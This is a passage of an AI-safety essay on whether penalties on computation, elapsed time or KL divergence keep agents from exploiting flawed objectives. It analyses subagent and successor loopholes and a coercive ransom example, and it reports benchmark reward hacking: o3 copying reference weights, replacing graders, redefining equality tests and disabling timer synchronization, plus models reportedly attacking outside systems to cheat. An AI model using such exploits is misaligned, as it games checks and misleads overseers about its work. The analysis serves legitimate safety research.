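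Designers could change this by making the search risky for the agent. In a footnote, Weitzman allows for a chance that investigating an option causes an accident that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. Suppose that monitors read the agent's reasoning and might shut it down for considering an escape, making it lose everything it would have earned on this decision and the next ten. Once the chance of a shutdown reached about 1%, the agent in the example would ignore even an idea with a 5% chance of working, though the monitors would be deterring it, not the charge for thinking.

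Another of Hay and colleagues' results limits how long an agent will deliberate. On average, the number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by c, the deduction for each computation. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would expect to do if it knew the worth of every option from the start. In the slot-machine model it is at most 1 point, so at c = 0.02 the limit is 50 draws. If the agent sees a 10% chance of an escape worth 200 points, the limit rises to about 1,050. The same deduction can therefore allow very different amounts of thinking, depending on what the agent believes it could find.

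The limit also applies only to the average. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent compares an action that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. It simulates the uncertain action repeatedly and stops when either successes or failures are far enough ahead. Deducting reward for each simulation makes long deliberations rare, but the results can keep cancelling out, so there is no number of simulations after which the agent is sure to have stopped.

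More capable deliberation can also weaken the protection. If an escape takes three steps of thought, and no single step is worth the effort by itself, an agent that looks only one step ahead will never start. Hay and colleagues tested such an agent on choices among 25 uncertain options. It quickly reached a point where no single computation could change its choice, and its performance levelled off. A "blinkered" agent, which considers any number of further computations but only about one option at a time, did significantly better than all the others they compared. It would also be better at finding a multi-step escape, even if each step took the same effort.

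Directed search also gets more out of each computation. Hay and colleagues modified a Go program to choose simulations by their value of information at the start of each search. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against a version using a standard method. If designers want a charge to limit what an agent can find, not just how much it computes, they may have to raise it as the agent's search improves.

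Real agents cannot follow any of these rules exactly. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that, for a standard class of planning problems, working out how long to think takes appreciably more computation than solving the original problem. The agent would then have to decide how long to spend on working that out, and so on without end. Kinniment acknowledges this regress and expects real agents to handle it partly through heuristics or simple behaviours learned in training. An agent that stops out of habit won't start searching for loopholes merely because a calculation favours it, but it also may not search less when designers increase the penalty for thinking. Researchers therefore have to measure how much such a penalty restrains real models.

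### Delegation and successor agents

The loophole in Kinniment's own example is delegation, which the agent may find without much searching. *The subagent problem is really hard*, a short essay on AI control, discusses the instruction "achieve X using only this many computer cycles". An agent could follow this instruction by creating a subagent that pursues X without the limit, as long as it can build the subagent within its own allowance.

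The penalty still has some force, because it applies to the thinking the agent does while building a way to avoid it. In the stopping model, escaping the penalty is worth 0.2 points per later decision, and each draw loses the agent 0.02 points. Escape is therefore worth up to ten draws' worth of construction for each decision ahead, or 1,000 draws' worth for a job of 100 decisions. Quadrupling the penalty per draw halves that limit. A strong penalty could deter the agent from building a subagent that takes great effort to design, but it would do little against one that the agent can start with a single command, as many AI models already can.

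Designers could try to penalize the agent for its subagents' thinking too, but they would first have to define a subagent. *The subagent problem is really hard* gives hard cases such as a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be a slow computer. The essay's best definition is a reactive intelligence with planning abilities, but the agent could get around this by building subagents that aren't reactive in the specified way.

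*Tackling the subagent problem*, a follow-up, tries to measure how much information a subagent processes. In its example, a paperclip is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Before an AI is put to sleep, it can program a simple robot to open a door for it. The paperclip's location is announced once the AI is asleep. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to the announcement always succeeds. The difference between these success rates roughly measures how much the robot's own processing contributes.

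The measure has a problem when a human guard stands in the robot's way. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking. A robot with a cannon has to see where the guard is, and an unarmed robot has to bargain with the guard or trick them, which takes far more information processing. A penalty on information processing would therefore be smallest for the robot with the bomb. The follow-up predicts that the approach will probably fail unless something is added to it.

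Charging for a different resource doesn't solve the problem. One reader of Kinniment's post suggested charging for negentropy, roughly the capacity of a physical system to do useful work, instead of computation or energy, and thought this would make the system "genuinely bounded". But *Tackling the subagent problem* lists a limit on negentropy among the restrictions that subagents tend to evade. An agent charged only for the negentropy it uses itself can have something else use it instead, while a charge on all use anywhere gives the agent a reason to reduce human activity as well.

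*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a gridworld in which a robot can completely escape a penalty by building another robot. The first robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button, and it is penalized if its actions change how easily it could reach a red button. It builds a second robot from nearby parts and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. Throughout the construction, the first robot could still reach the red button as easily as before, so under one version of the penalty it isn't penalized. It then stands still, which also incurs no penalty, while the second robot acts. A penalty on thinking has a similar weakness. Once an agent has handed over its task, it minimizes the penalty by staying idle. Checking on its subagent would take thought, so the penalty also discourages supervision.

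An agent might instead modify itself. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that becoming a maximiser is often the easiest way for a satisficer to meet its threshold. A maximiser always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so it serves the goal at least as well as a satisficer would. Becoming one takes less effort than following the honest strategy if that strategy is complicated and the self-modification is simple.

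A reader's example shows that a satisficer may even have to rewrite itself as a maximiser to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer whose target is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9 but gets 10 if she turns them down. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss Sally expects 8.5, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximiser before the game begins, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expected total to 9.

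Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* distinguishes between tolerating one's way of thinking and insisting on it. A satisficer is *reflectively consistent* because it approves of building another satisficer, but it isn't *reflectively stable* because it may also approve of building a maximiser. An agent that cares only about paperclips has a reflectively stable goal, since any successor it builds will also care only about paperclips.

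Kinniment suggests that her agent might be reflectively stable by default. This need not conflict with Arbital's worry that a lazy agent would build a maximiser, because the two positions apply to different penalties. In Kinniment's model, the penalty covers all of the search, so a successor's thinking also counts as a loss under the agent's own goal. A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* similarly argued that a satisficer no longer gains from becoming a maximiser if its limits are part of its utility function.

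If the penalty on thinking has a gap, the agent is less stable than a satisficer, which is willing to build a maximiser but gains nothing by it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent has no wish to change its goal to something easier. But Kinniment's agent could meet both conditions and still escape the penalty. If its current utility function penalises only computation on its own processor, it would strongly favour building a successor that thinks without limit on another machine. It could therefore lose its mildness while keeping its flawed goal.

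Arguments that an agent will build only successors like itself are known as tiling arguments. Demski states in *Understanding Trust* that any property such an argument relies on must also pass from each agent to the next, or the argument fails. Self-protection therefore requires that a successor also be penalized for thinking, heavily enough that it still settles for ordinary plans. Similarly, Arbital suggests that building a second AI could count as a mild solution if the second AI is as mild as the first.

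A penalty that covers only part of a successor's thinking gives only partial stability. Suppose it covers half, so that the successor's effective penalty is 0.01 points per draw instead of 0.02. Each decision is then worth about 0.06 points more if the successor makes it. Over 100 decisions, the gain is nearly 6 points, enough to offset the penalty on almost 300 draws' worth of construction. The successor then faces the same choice about building a successor of its own, but its lower penalty gives it less reason to stop thinking early.

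## Is a penalty on time harder to evade?

To penalise computation, designers have to define which computation belongs to the agent, and an agent can exploit gaps in that definition by delegating its thinking. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors proposed penalising elapsed time instead. An hour passes whether the agent works, starts a subagent or waits for a delivery, so a time penalty should be harder to avoid by moving the work elsewhere.

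### Linsefors's proposal

Linsefors's objective is the time penalty given earlier, U(T) − λT. The engineer sets λ, and the agent chooses T as part of its plan. The score U(T) depends only on the state of the world at time T, and it has an upper and a lower limit.

These conditions limit how long the agent will plan to work. If it stops at once, it gets at least Umin. If it works until T, it gets at most Umax − λT. Working until T can therefore pay only if

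T ≤ (Umax − Umin)/λ

Suppose the coding assistant's score runs from 0 to 1 and a penalty subtracts 0.01 points for each hour it works. It will never plan to work for more than 100 hours. If the program already scores 0.6, the assistant can gain at most 0.4, and the limit falls to 40 hours.

It will usually stop much sooner. If the score after T hours is 1 − e^(−T/5), the gain from further work drops below 0.01 points per hour after about 15 hours. By then the assistant has a score of 0.95 and a penalty of 0.15. Linsefors lets the agent choose T because designers don't know in advance when returns will diminish, so they can't set a sensible deadline.

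The limit is less firm if the agent can decide as it works whether to continue, because the hours it has already spent don't affect that choice. Suppose each hour of work has a 5% chance of solving a problem and raising the score from 0 to 1. Another hour then adds 0.05 points on average and incurs a penalty of 0.01, however long the agent has been trying, so it continues until it solves the problem. This takes 20 hours on average, but more than 100 in about 0.6% of cases. The formula therefore limits only the average length of a run, unless the agent has to fix T at the outset.

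Linsefors argued for some kind of penalty because the objective then has to be only almost right, rather than exactly right. She preferred penalising time to penalising impact because impact is so hard to define. If the measure of impact relies on the agent's own understanding of human values, it gives no extra protection when that understanding is wrong. If it doesn't, designers have to find a neutral measure of change in a world that can change in countless ways. One reader asked why attainable utility preservation, an existing impact measure, would need any input about values. Time avoids this dispute because it is a single quantity that can be measured without judging what matters.

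### Delegated and parallel work

Linsefors also thought a time penalty would have fewer loopholes, though she called this an intuition. She wanted T to be real physical time, not clock ticks or a count of operations, so that the penalty would cover both computing and acting.

However, the penalty for an hour is the same whether the agent uses one machine or a thousand. This gives the agent a reason to delegate as much as possible, since many subagents working at once will finish sooner. In the stopping model, an agent that lost 0.02 points per plan considered five plans on average, for an average penalty of 0.1 points, and took a loophole in 0.5% of decisions. If 100 subagents can each consider a plan in the time that one plan used to take, the agent loses only 0.02 points for 100 plans, and there is a 9.5% chance that at least one is a loophole.

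One reader suggested a penalty that would partly correct this. General relativity has no universal definition of "the same moment", so the reader proposed replacing T with the size of a region of space and time around the agent's starting point. The penalty would then increase if an agent spread its work over a wide area, as well as if it took a long time. The agent could still fit more processors into the same room. The reader considered measuring the total computation inside the region, but thought this might be hard to define, which is the difficulty a time penalty was meant to avoid.

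### An agent in a hurry

Another reader pointed out that the agent still picks the best of all combinations of plan and stopping time, so the optimization inside it may not be mild. The penalty weakens this search only if comparing plans takes time and the agent can stop comparing early. The reader accepted that the penalty might count the time an embedded agent spends on its own comparisons, but doubted that anyone knew how much control the agent would have over them. In a trained model, much of the search may also have happened during training, before T starts.

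An agent can also do harm by hurrying. Suppose it scores 1 if a certain widget exists and 0 otherwise, and that ordering the parts in the normal way takes three weeks. One reader imagined the agent seizing nuclear weapons and holding the world to ransom to force everyone at the factory to work without rest until they die of exhaustion. The agent might also build the widget faster with self-replicating nanotechnology, even if the nanotechnology is toxic.

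Suppose the ransom plan takes two days. At λ = 0.001 points per hour, the normal order loses about 0.5 points to the penalty and the ransom about 0.05, so the ransom scores nearly half a point higher. A smaller λ narrows the difference but never reverses it. At 0.01 points per hour, the penalty on the normal order is 5 points, which is more than the widget is worth, while the penalty on the ransom is only 0.48. The agent will then either use coercion or do nothing. Between about 0.002 and 0.021 points per hour, the penalty rules out only the harmless plan. Above that range the agent gives up on both plans, which is the case the reader described in remarking that a large enough λ makes the AI safe and useless.

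The agent in this example obeys the penalty, so a better clock would not help. Linsefors expected the penalty mainly to stop the AI from pursuing a flawed objective too hard. She expected it to do little about side effects that designers had not tried to specify, and she recommended adding some explicit pressure against destroying the world.

The proposal also leaves open what the agent does after T. An agent unsure whether T has arrived would act as if it hadn't, since only then do its actions still count, and Linsefors expected its behaviour to become stranger as this grew less likely. She therefore suggested adding a reward for shutting down:

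U(T) − λT + P(the AI is off at time T)

She could find no objective definition of "off". Her best attempt counts the AI as off if a human shown the state of the world at T would agree that it and all its subagents and successors are off. She suggested also asking whether the world was worse off or in greater danger than at the start.

A reader objected that an agent could often do best by building a powerful subagent and then switching itself off. Whether this works depends on what U measures. If U is the speed of the program at T, the subagent has to finish its work before T, and the agent is penalised for every hour that takes. If U is the probability that the program will eventually be fast, the agent can start a subagent and choose a T a few minutes away, and the subagent's work after T isn't penalised. The reader suggested rewarding only past achievements, and perhaps making stopping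 at T part of the reward's definition.

Another reader doubted that a human could judge the result by looking at the world at T. An AI might alter physics data so that people later run a catastrophic experiment they believe is safe. At T, the AI and all its subagents could be off, and nothing would look wrong.

The reader who raised the subagent problem also pointed out that an AI normally has a reason to fool the humans who judge its results, but may find it easier to be honest when short of time. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* similarly argues that penalising the computation used in training disfavours programs that only pretend to be good. A time penalty favours honesty only if deceiving the judge takes longer than doing the work, and it favours deception when the work is slow and the judge checks little.

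### Tasks scored on running time

Experiments with coding agents show how AI systems behave when their score depends on running time, as it does in two of the seven original RE-Bench tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes both. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent has to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and in Optimize a Kernel, it has to write a fast GPU program that computes running totals. The score in both is the logarithm of the running time, and lower is better.

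A false clock reading can raise a program's score much more with the logarithm than with Linsefors's penalty. His penalty is λT, so a clock that wrongly shows zero raises the score by at most λT. With a logarithm, every tenfold cut in the reading raises the score by the same amount, so a program that appears to take almost no time can get an almost unlimited score.

METR found a high rate of reward hacking on RE-Bench, including one task that o3 hacked in every run. That task was very probably Optimize LLM Foundry, because METR chose it for its follow-up tests and METR's hacking rate on it was almost 100%, according to the reproduction mentioned earlier.

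The exploit on this task gets around the validity check and doesn't tamper with the timer. A solution is valid if the weights it produces differ from those of a reference model by less than 5.3 in total. A script can pass this check without training anything by copying the reference weights. It finishes almost immediately, and the timer records its run time accurately.

METR's post describes three other exploits in detail, and only one interferes with timing. In that one, the kernel described earlier, o3 disabled the synchronization that the timer relied on. In the second, o3 redefined the equality test so that any answer would count as correct, then skipped the calculation. In the third, on a set of programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the grader with a function that always returned a perfect score.

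Asking o3 not to hack had little effect. METR added different instructions to the Optimize LLM Foundry prompt and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack, with 20 runs for each version. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 70% when METR told o3 that researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces these results.

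A course participant did the reproduction as a one-week project, and it was published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. A GPT-5 judge marked all ten runs on the same task as reward hacking. In one run, o3 wrote that "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". Telling o3 that it had to train its own model and could not just copy the reference made no difference, nor did rewriting the prompt as a casual request from a colleague.

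Hacking fell to three of ten runs when the prompt ended with an added sentence, "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification". A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000, though the project relied on one AI judge and tested one task. The participant guessed that the sentence made o3 treat the rules as enforced. If so, o3 responded to a penalty on cheating rather than a penalty on time.

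Other models do not necessarily hack the same task. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon's model changed the batch size and learning rate, failed the check on the weights, reverted a change and then reached a valid solution. The paper gives no hacking rate, and it criticizes the model for relying on trial and error.

GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries, provides broader evidence. Its developers had GPT-5 review each patch several times and took the majority verdict. Averaged across models, 30% of attempts were reward hacks, and 18% were reward hacks that also passed the correctness tests. For o3, hacks that passed the tests made up as much as 30% of attempts.

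Most of these exploits changed the work being timed rather than the timer. GPT-5 replaced part of a mathematical function with a table of 65,536 stored answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced a check of every entry in a list with a check of three, and a Gemini model deleted a feature that the tests did not cover. o3 came closest to tampering with the measurement when it made Python load a different copy of the NumPy library, so that the benchmark timed the wrong code.

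GSO counts a task as solved only if the patch achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up, and any further speed-up earns nothing. Only 1–5% of attempts were hacks that met this threshold. The developers concluded that most exploits are crude tricks that fail a strict standard. Capping the score also gives an agent less to gain from an absurdly low running time, much as an upper limit on U does in Linsefors's formula.

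### Tampering with the timer

Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA counted each kind of exploit separately in the GPU submissions they flagged:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Falsifies the measured time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% | No |
| Overriding the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Yes |
| Hiding work on streams the timer does not cover | 100 | 2.5% | Yes |
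| Saving a result and returning it during timed runs | 67 | 1.6% | No |

Even a perfect clock would have prevented less than half of the hacking. The two exploits that falsify the time make up about 40% of the 589 flagged submissions. In most of the others, the timer accurately measured a program that had done less work than it should have.

One submission got a falsely fast time through a bug that would be easy to write by accident. It recorded a sequence of GPU operations for later replay, but the recording missed the operation that did the calculation. The first run produced the right answer and passed the correctness check, but the timed replays did nothing. A search over many candidate programs can produce such a bug without any intention to cheat, and the bug will improve the program's score.

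Training on running time can reinforce exploits in the same way. *CUDA-L1* found that almost a third of the model's programs hid work from the timer on extra streams, and concluded that instructions in the prompt would not be enough to stop this. The researchers changed the timer to wait for every stream before stopping, and capped unusually high rewards during training so that no single solution, legitimate or not, could dominate an update. The reported average speed-up of the finished system was 3.12 times, compared with an apparent 18 times before the timer was fixed.

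Similar exploits have continued in 2026. In early runs described in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the program sometimes appeared to run more than 1,000 times faster because it returned saved outputs after its first iteration. The paper attributes this to the agents' full view of the project's code, and the developers then added rules against hacking to every agent's prompt. On a suite of software tasks, METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

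Benchmark designers have increasingly responded by protecting the timer. Lin and colleagues check whether a program has replaced the timing functions, and they ban extra streams, although some legitimate programs would use them. They also have a person review any program that might become a new baseline, because new exploits still appear. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another family of AI chips, requires the evaluator to keep control of the whole measurement and rejects any run whose timing can no longer be trusted. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the timer in a separate process that the generated program cannot reach, and measures how quickly a complete AI service responds to users.

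### What timed tasks can show about a penalty on search

In all these tasks, as in the GPU example at the start, the clock timed only the program, not the agent's search. NVIDIA's agents had a fixed budget of time and money, but finishing early did not improve their score, so they could use the whole budget to look for exploits. Their results don't show that an agent would search just as hard if searching lowered its score.

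An agent might still be able to tamper with a timer on its own work. Developers would probably measure the time by subtracting a task's recorded start from its recorded end. An agent that can edit either record can erase the whole penalty, just as it could by editing a log of its tokens.

Linsefors's objective avoids the problem in theory because it refers to physical time, which does not change when someone alters a clock. But developers can only train a system on a measurement of that time. The system may learn to finish sooner or to make the recorded time shorter, and the two look the same in training until the system finds a way to alter the record.

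Elapsed time has one practical advantage over computation, which is that an outsider can measure it without knowing what the agent did. The developer's server only has to record when it sent the task and when it received the answer, without finding every subagent or deciding which processors count. An agent confined to its own machine could not change those records by editing its files.

However, an agent's reach depends on its abilities. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Putting the clock on a different machine may not protect it from agents this capable.

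## Does a KL penalty limit how far a flawed reward is exploited?

A penalty on computation or time discourages search, whereas a KL penalty discourages behaviour that is unusual for the reference policy, regardless of how much search led to it. If the coding assistant's reference policy often reads the grader's answers, the trained assistant can do the same with almost no penalty, even after deliberating for hours. But it incurs a large penalty if it always writes a brilliant algorithm that the reference policy almost never writes, even if it thinks of the algorithm at once.

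The self-protection argument therefore doesn't apply directly, because a KL penalty gives neither the model nor its developer a reason to search less. It may still make some loopholes harder to find, since training draws its attempts from the current policy. Suppose the reference policy would use a certain exploit once in a million attempts. If the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, a training run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including the exploit. Once an attempt succeeds, the penalty only discourages repeating it, and the outcome depends on how large the penalty is relative to the reward.

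### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

The policy that maximises E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) has an exact formula:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(U(x)/β) / Z

Here x is a complete response and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief using new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, the score is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. On this reading, a flawed score is misleading evidence, and β determines how much weight it gets.

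In the earlier two-outcome example, the reference policy uses the timer exploit 1% of the time, and the exploit scores one point more than honest work. The formula gives these results:

| β | Factor favouring the exploit | How often the optimal policy uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Most of the change happens between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Designers who don't know that the exploit exists, or how much it scores, can't tell which side of that range they are on. Choosing a large β doesn't make them safe either, because it holds back an equally rare genuine improvement just as much. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, makes the same point about pairs of outputs. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on their proxy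 rewards. When the worse output has the higher proxy reward, the optimal policy produces it more often.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it. The exploit in this example is part of the target, so a better training algorithm would bring the model closer to the 99.6%.

A KL penalty gives more protection when the proxy is a pass-or-fail test. All passing responses then have the same score, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps their relative frequencies the same as in the reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty thus selects one policy from the many that would score equally well without it. If the reference policy passes honestly 20% of the time and by an exploit 1% of the time, the optimal policy uses the exploit in at most one response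 in 21, however small β is. Without the penalty, a policy that always uses the exploit would score as well as one that always passes honestly.

This protection, like the self-protection argument, depends on honest successes being common. If the reference policy solved a problem honestly only once in 10,000 attempts, the same exploit would make up 99% of the passing responses.

### Heavy-tailed errors

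Many scores, such as a measured speed-up, have no obvious upper limit, so a rare response can score extremely high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what a KL penalty does in such cases. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if, under the reference policy, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows.

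"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true utility is light-tailed, the utility of these policies approaches that of the reference policy as their divergence shrinks, so in the limit all of the apparent gain is error.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. It then exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million responses, and averages 20,000 when it does. A new policy raises this probability to one in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. This adds 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 points to the average proxy reward, and the divergence is

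0.001 · ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.01 nats

With β = 1, the policy gains 20 points and incurs a penalty of 0.01. It can gain more by exploiting rarer, larger errors. Raising the probability of an error above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ adds 200 points but increases the KL divergence by only 0.0017 nats.

A light-tailed error gives a very different result. If the error instead follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, raising its mean by 20 points requires a KL divergence of at least 20 − ln 21, or about 17 nats. An exponential distribution with a mean of 21 achieves this minimum.

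The general proof follows the same steps as the example. Choose any gain c, and raise the probability that the error exceeds t to c/t. The average rises by about c or more, because every error in that group is larger than t. For large t, the divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t))

If the tail is heavy, P(X > t) eventually exceeds e^(−a·t) for any positive number a. The logarithm is then less than a·t, and the divergence is less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c or more.

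The true utility V can't rise in the same way if it is light-tailed. For a given KL divergence, the average of V rises most when the probability of each outcome is multiplied by an exponential factor in V. If V is light-tailed, a divergence near zero allows only a slight reweighting of this kind, and so only a slight increase in the average.

Such a policy would be hard to recognise from its behaviour, since in the first example it acts like the reference policy in 999 out of 1,000 responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post that explains the result, the team first wrote that the two might be impossible to tell apart. A reader objected that the extreme responses would have to appear in training, where their huge rewards would make them easy to catch, and the team changed "impossible" to "difficult". They still worried about future training methods that optimize better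 and are too opaque for people to see outliers in the reward.

The reader's objection also limits what the theorem implies about training, since it proves that exploiting policies exist but not that training will find them. An exploit with a probability of one in 100 million has about a 1% chance of appearing in a million attempts. For now, the small number of attempts may protect against such exploits better than the KL penalty does, but developers weaken this protection when they train for longer or explore more efficiently.

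### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for cases where the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit. In these cases, the true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The formula for π* helps to explain this, because its factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the policy therefore weights high utility exactly as strongly as it would without the error.

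For example, suppose the utility V and the error X are independent standard normal variables. The optimal policy then has an average utility of 1/β, an average error of 1/β and a KL divergence of 1/β² nats. At β = 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 4 points, of which only 2 are real. Halving β doubles both the real gain and the error, so weakening the penalty still increases utility.

The penalty doesn't protect the true utility in either of these cases. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can evade the penalty at any fixed weight, and with independent light-tailed errors, designers would get more utility from a weaker penalty. A KL penalty is most useful between these cases, when optimization first raises the true utility and then lowers it.

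A light tail does make a KL limit meaningful, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K) on average. The proof starts from a standard inequality, which says that for every positive t

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

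and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. At 10 nats, the top of the range that Hugging Face advises, the limit is about 4.5 standard deviations. The inequality works equally well for losses, so the average utility can't fall by more than this either. A KL limit therefore bounds the average harm if harm is light-tailed, but not if most of the expected harm comes from rare catastrophes.

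Kwa and colleagues show that the same problem can arise without a KL penalty. They consider an agent that picks at random among all responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much like a satisficer. If the error is independent of the utility and heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually leaves the agent with no more utility than the reference policy, because a very high proxy reward almost always comes from an extreme error rather than high utility. If the error is independent and has light enough tails, the agent's utility grows without limit. Choosing at random among acceptable plans, as a mild optimizer might, therefore doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors if the threshold is too high.

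### The tails of actual reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models trained to predict human preferences, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

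Random samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so the team also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only 2.24, and Llama would almost never generate it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. This suggests that the KL penalty would prevent exploits of this kind, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

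These models scored chat responses. According to the post on the theorem, heavy tails are much more likely in open-ended environments, especially when the reward depends on real-world outcomes. The run-time scores described earlier, which give an almost unlimited reward to a program that appears to take no time, are closer to that case than the chat scores are.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the reward's tail directly. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger reward model. To make the tail heavier, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores count for far more. Under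 a KL penalty, the reward used in training generally kept rising, while the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. They describe this as a stress test, since open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

They recommend replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of higher order, which gives more weight to large changes in probability. In the worked example, where the chance of a huge error rose by a factor of 100,000, the KL divergence was 0.01 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 was about 4.6 nats. In their experiments, higher orders kept the two reward models' scores in closer agreement. Their mathematical guarantee covers many heavy tails, but not power laws like the one in the worked example.

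Kwa and colleagues give several reasons why their result may not apply to a given training run. The exploiting policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and which policy a run reaches depends on the training dynamics. They think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which could allow real gains.

Designers can also rule out the result by capping the reward for each response, because very rare responses then can't add much to the average reward. Capping the average reward instead can make things worse. Once a policy is near the cap, it can improve its total only by reducing the divergence, which favours rare, extreme errors. Even a cap on each response has a disadvantage if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

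The independence assumption is the most doubtful part of the favourable result. In one counterexample, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but only mediocre responses have any error at all. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, so selecting harder still yields mediocre responses.

### Over-optimization and early stopping

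Experiments had already shown true performance falling under continued optimization. To avoid the expense of human judges, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimized language models against the proxies. As optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

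Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows d(a − b·log d), where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, it follows d(a − b·d). This second curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so a policy with four times the KL divergence of the best one scores no better than the initial policy. They fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, about 10 nats.

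Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve this trade-off. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warned that the result could be very sensitive to training settings.

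They also found that KL is a poor measure of how hard a method optimizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either score, while a well-targeted change can alter behaviour greatly and add little KL. A limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose for another.

The decline in the gold score seems to conflict with the theorem for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the score probably declines because errors and utility are not independent, since whatever makes a reward model overrate a response may also make the response worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

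Aouad and colleagues extend this work by asking how much divergence a given amount of preference data can justify. In their model, a policy trained on M comparisons can gain at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

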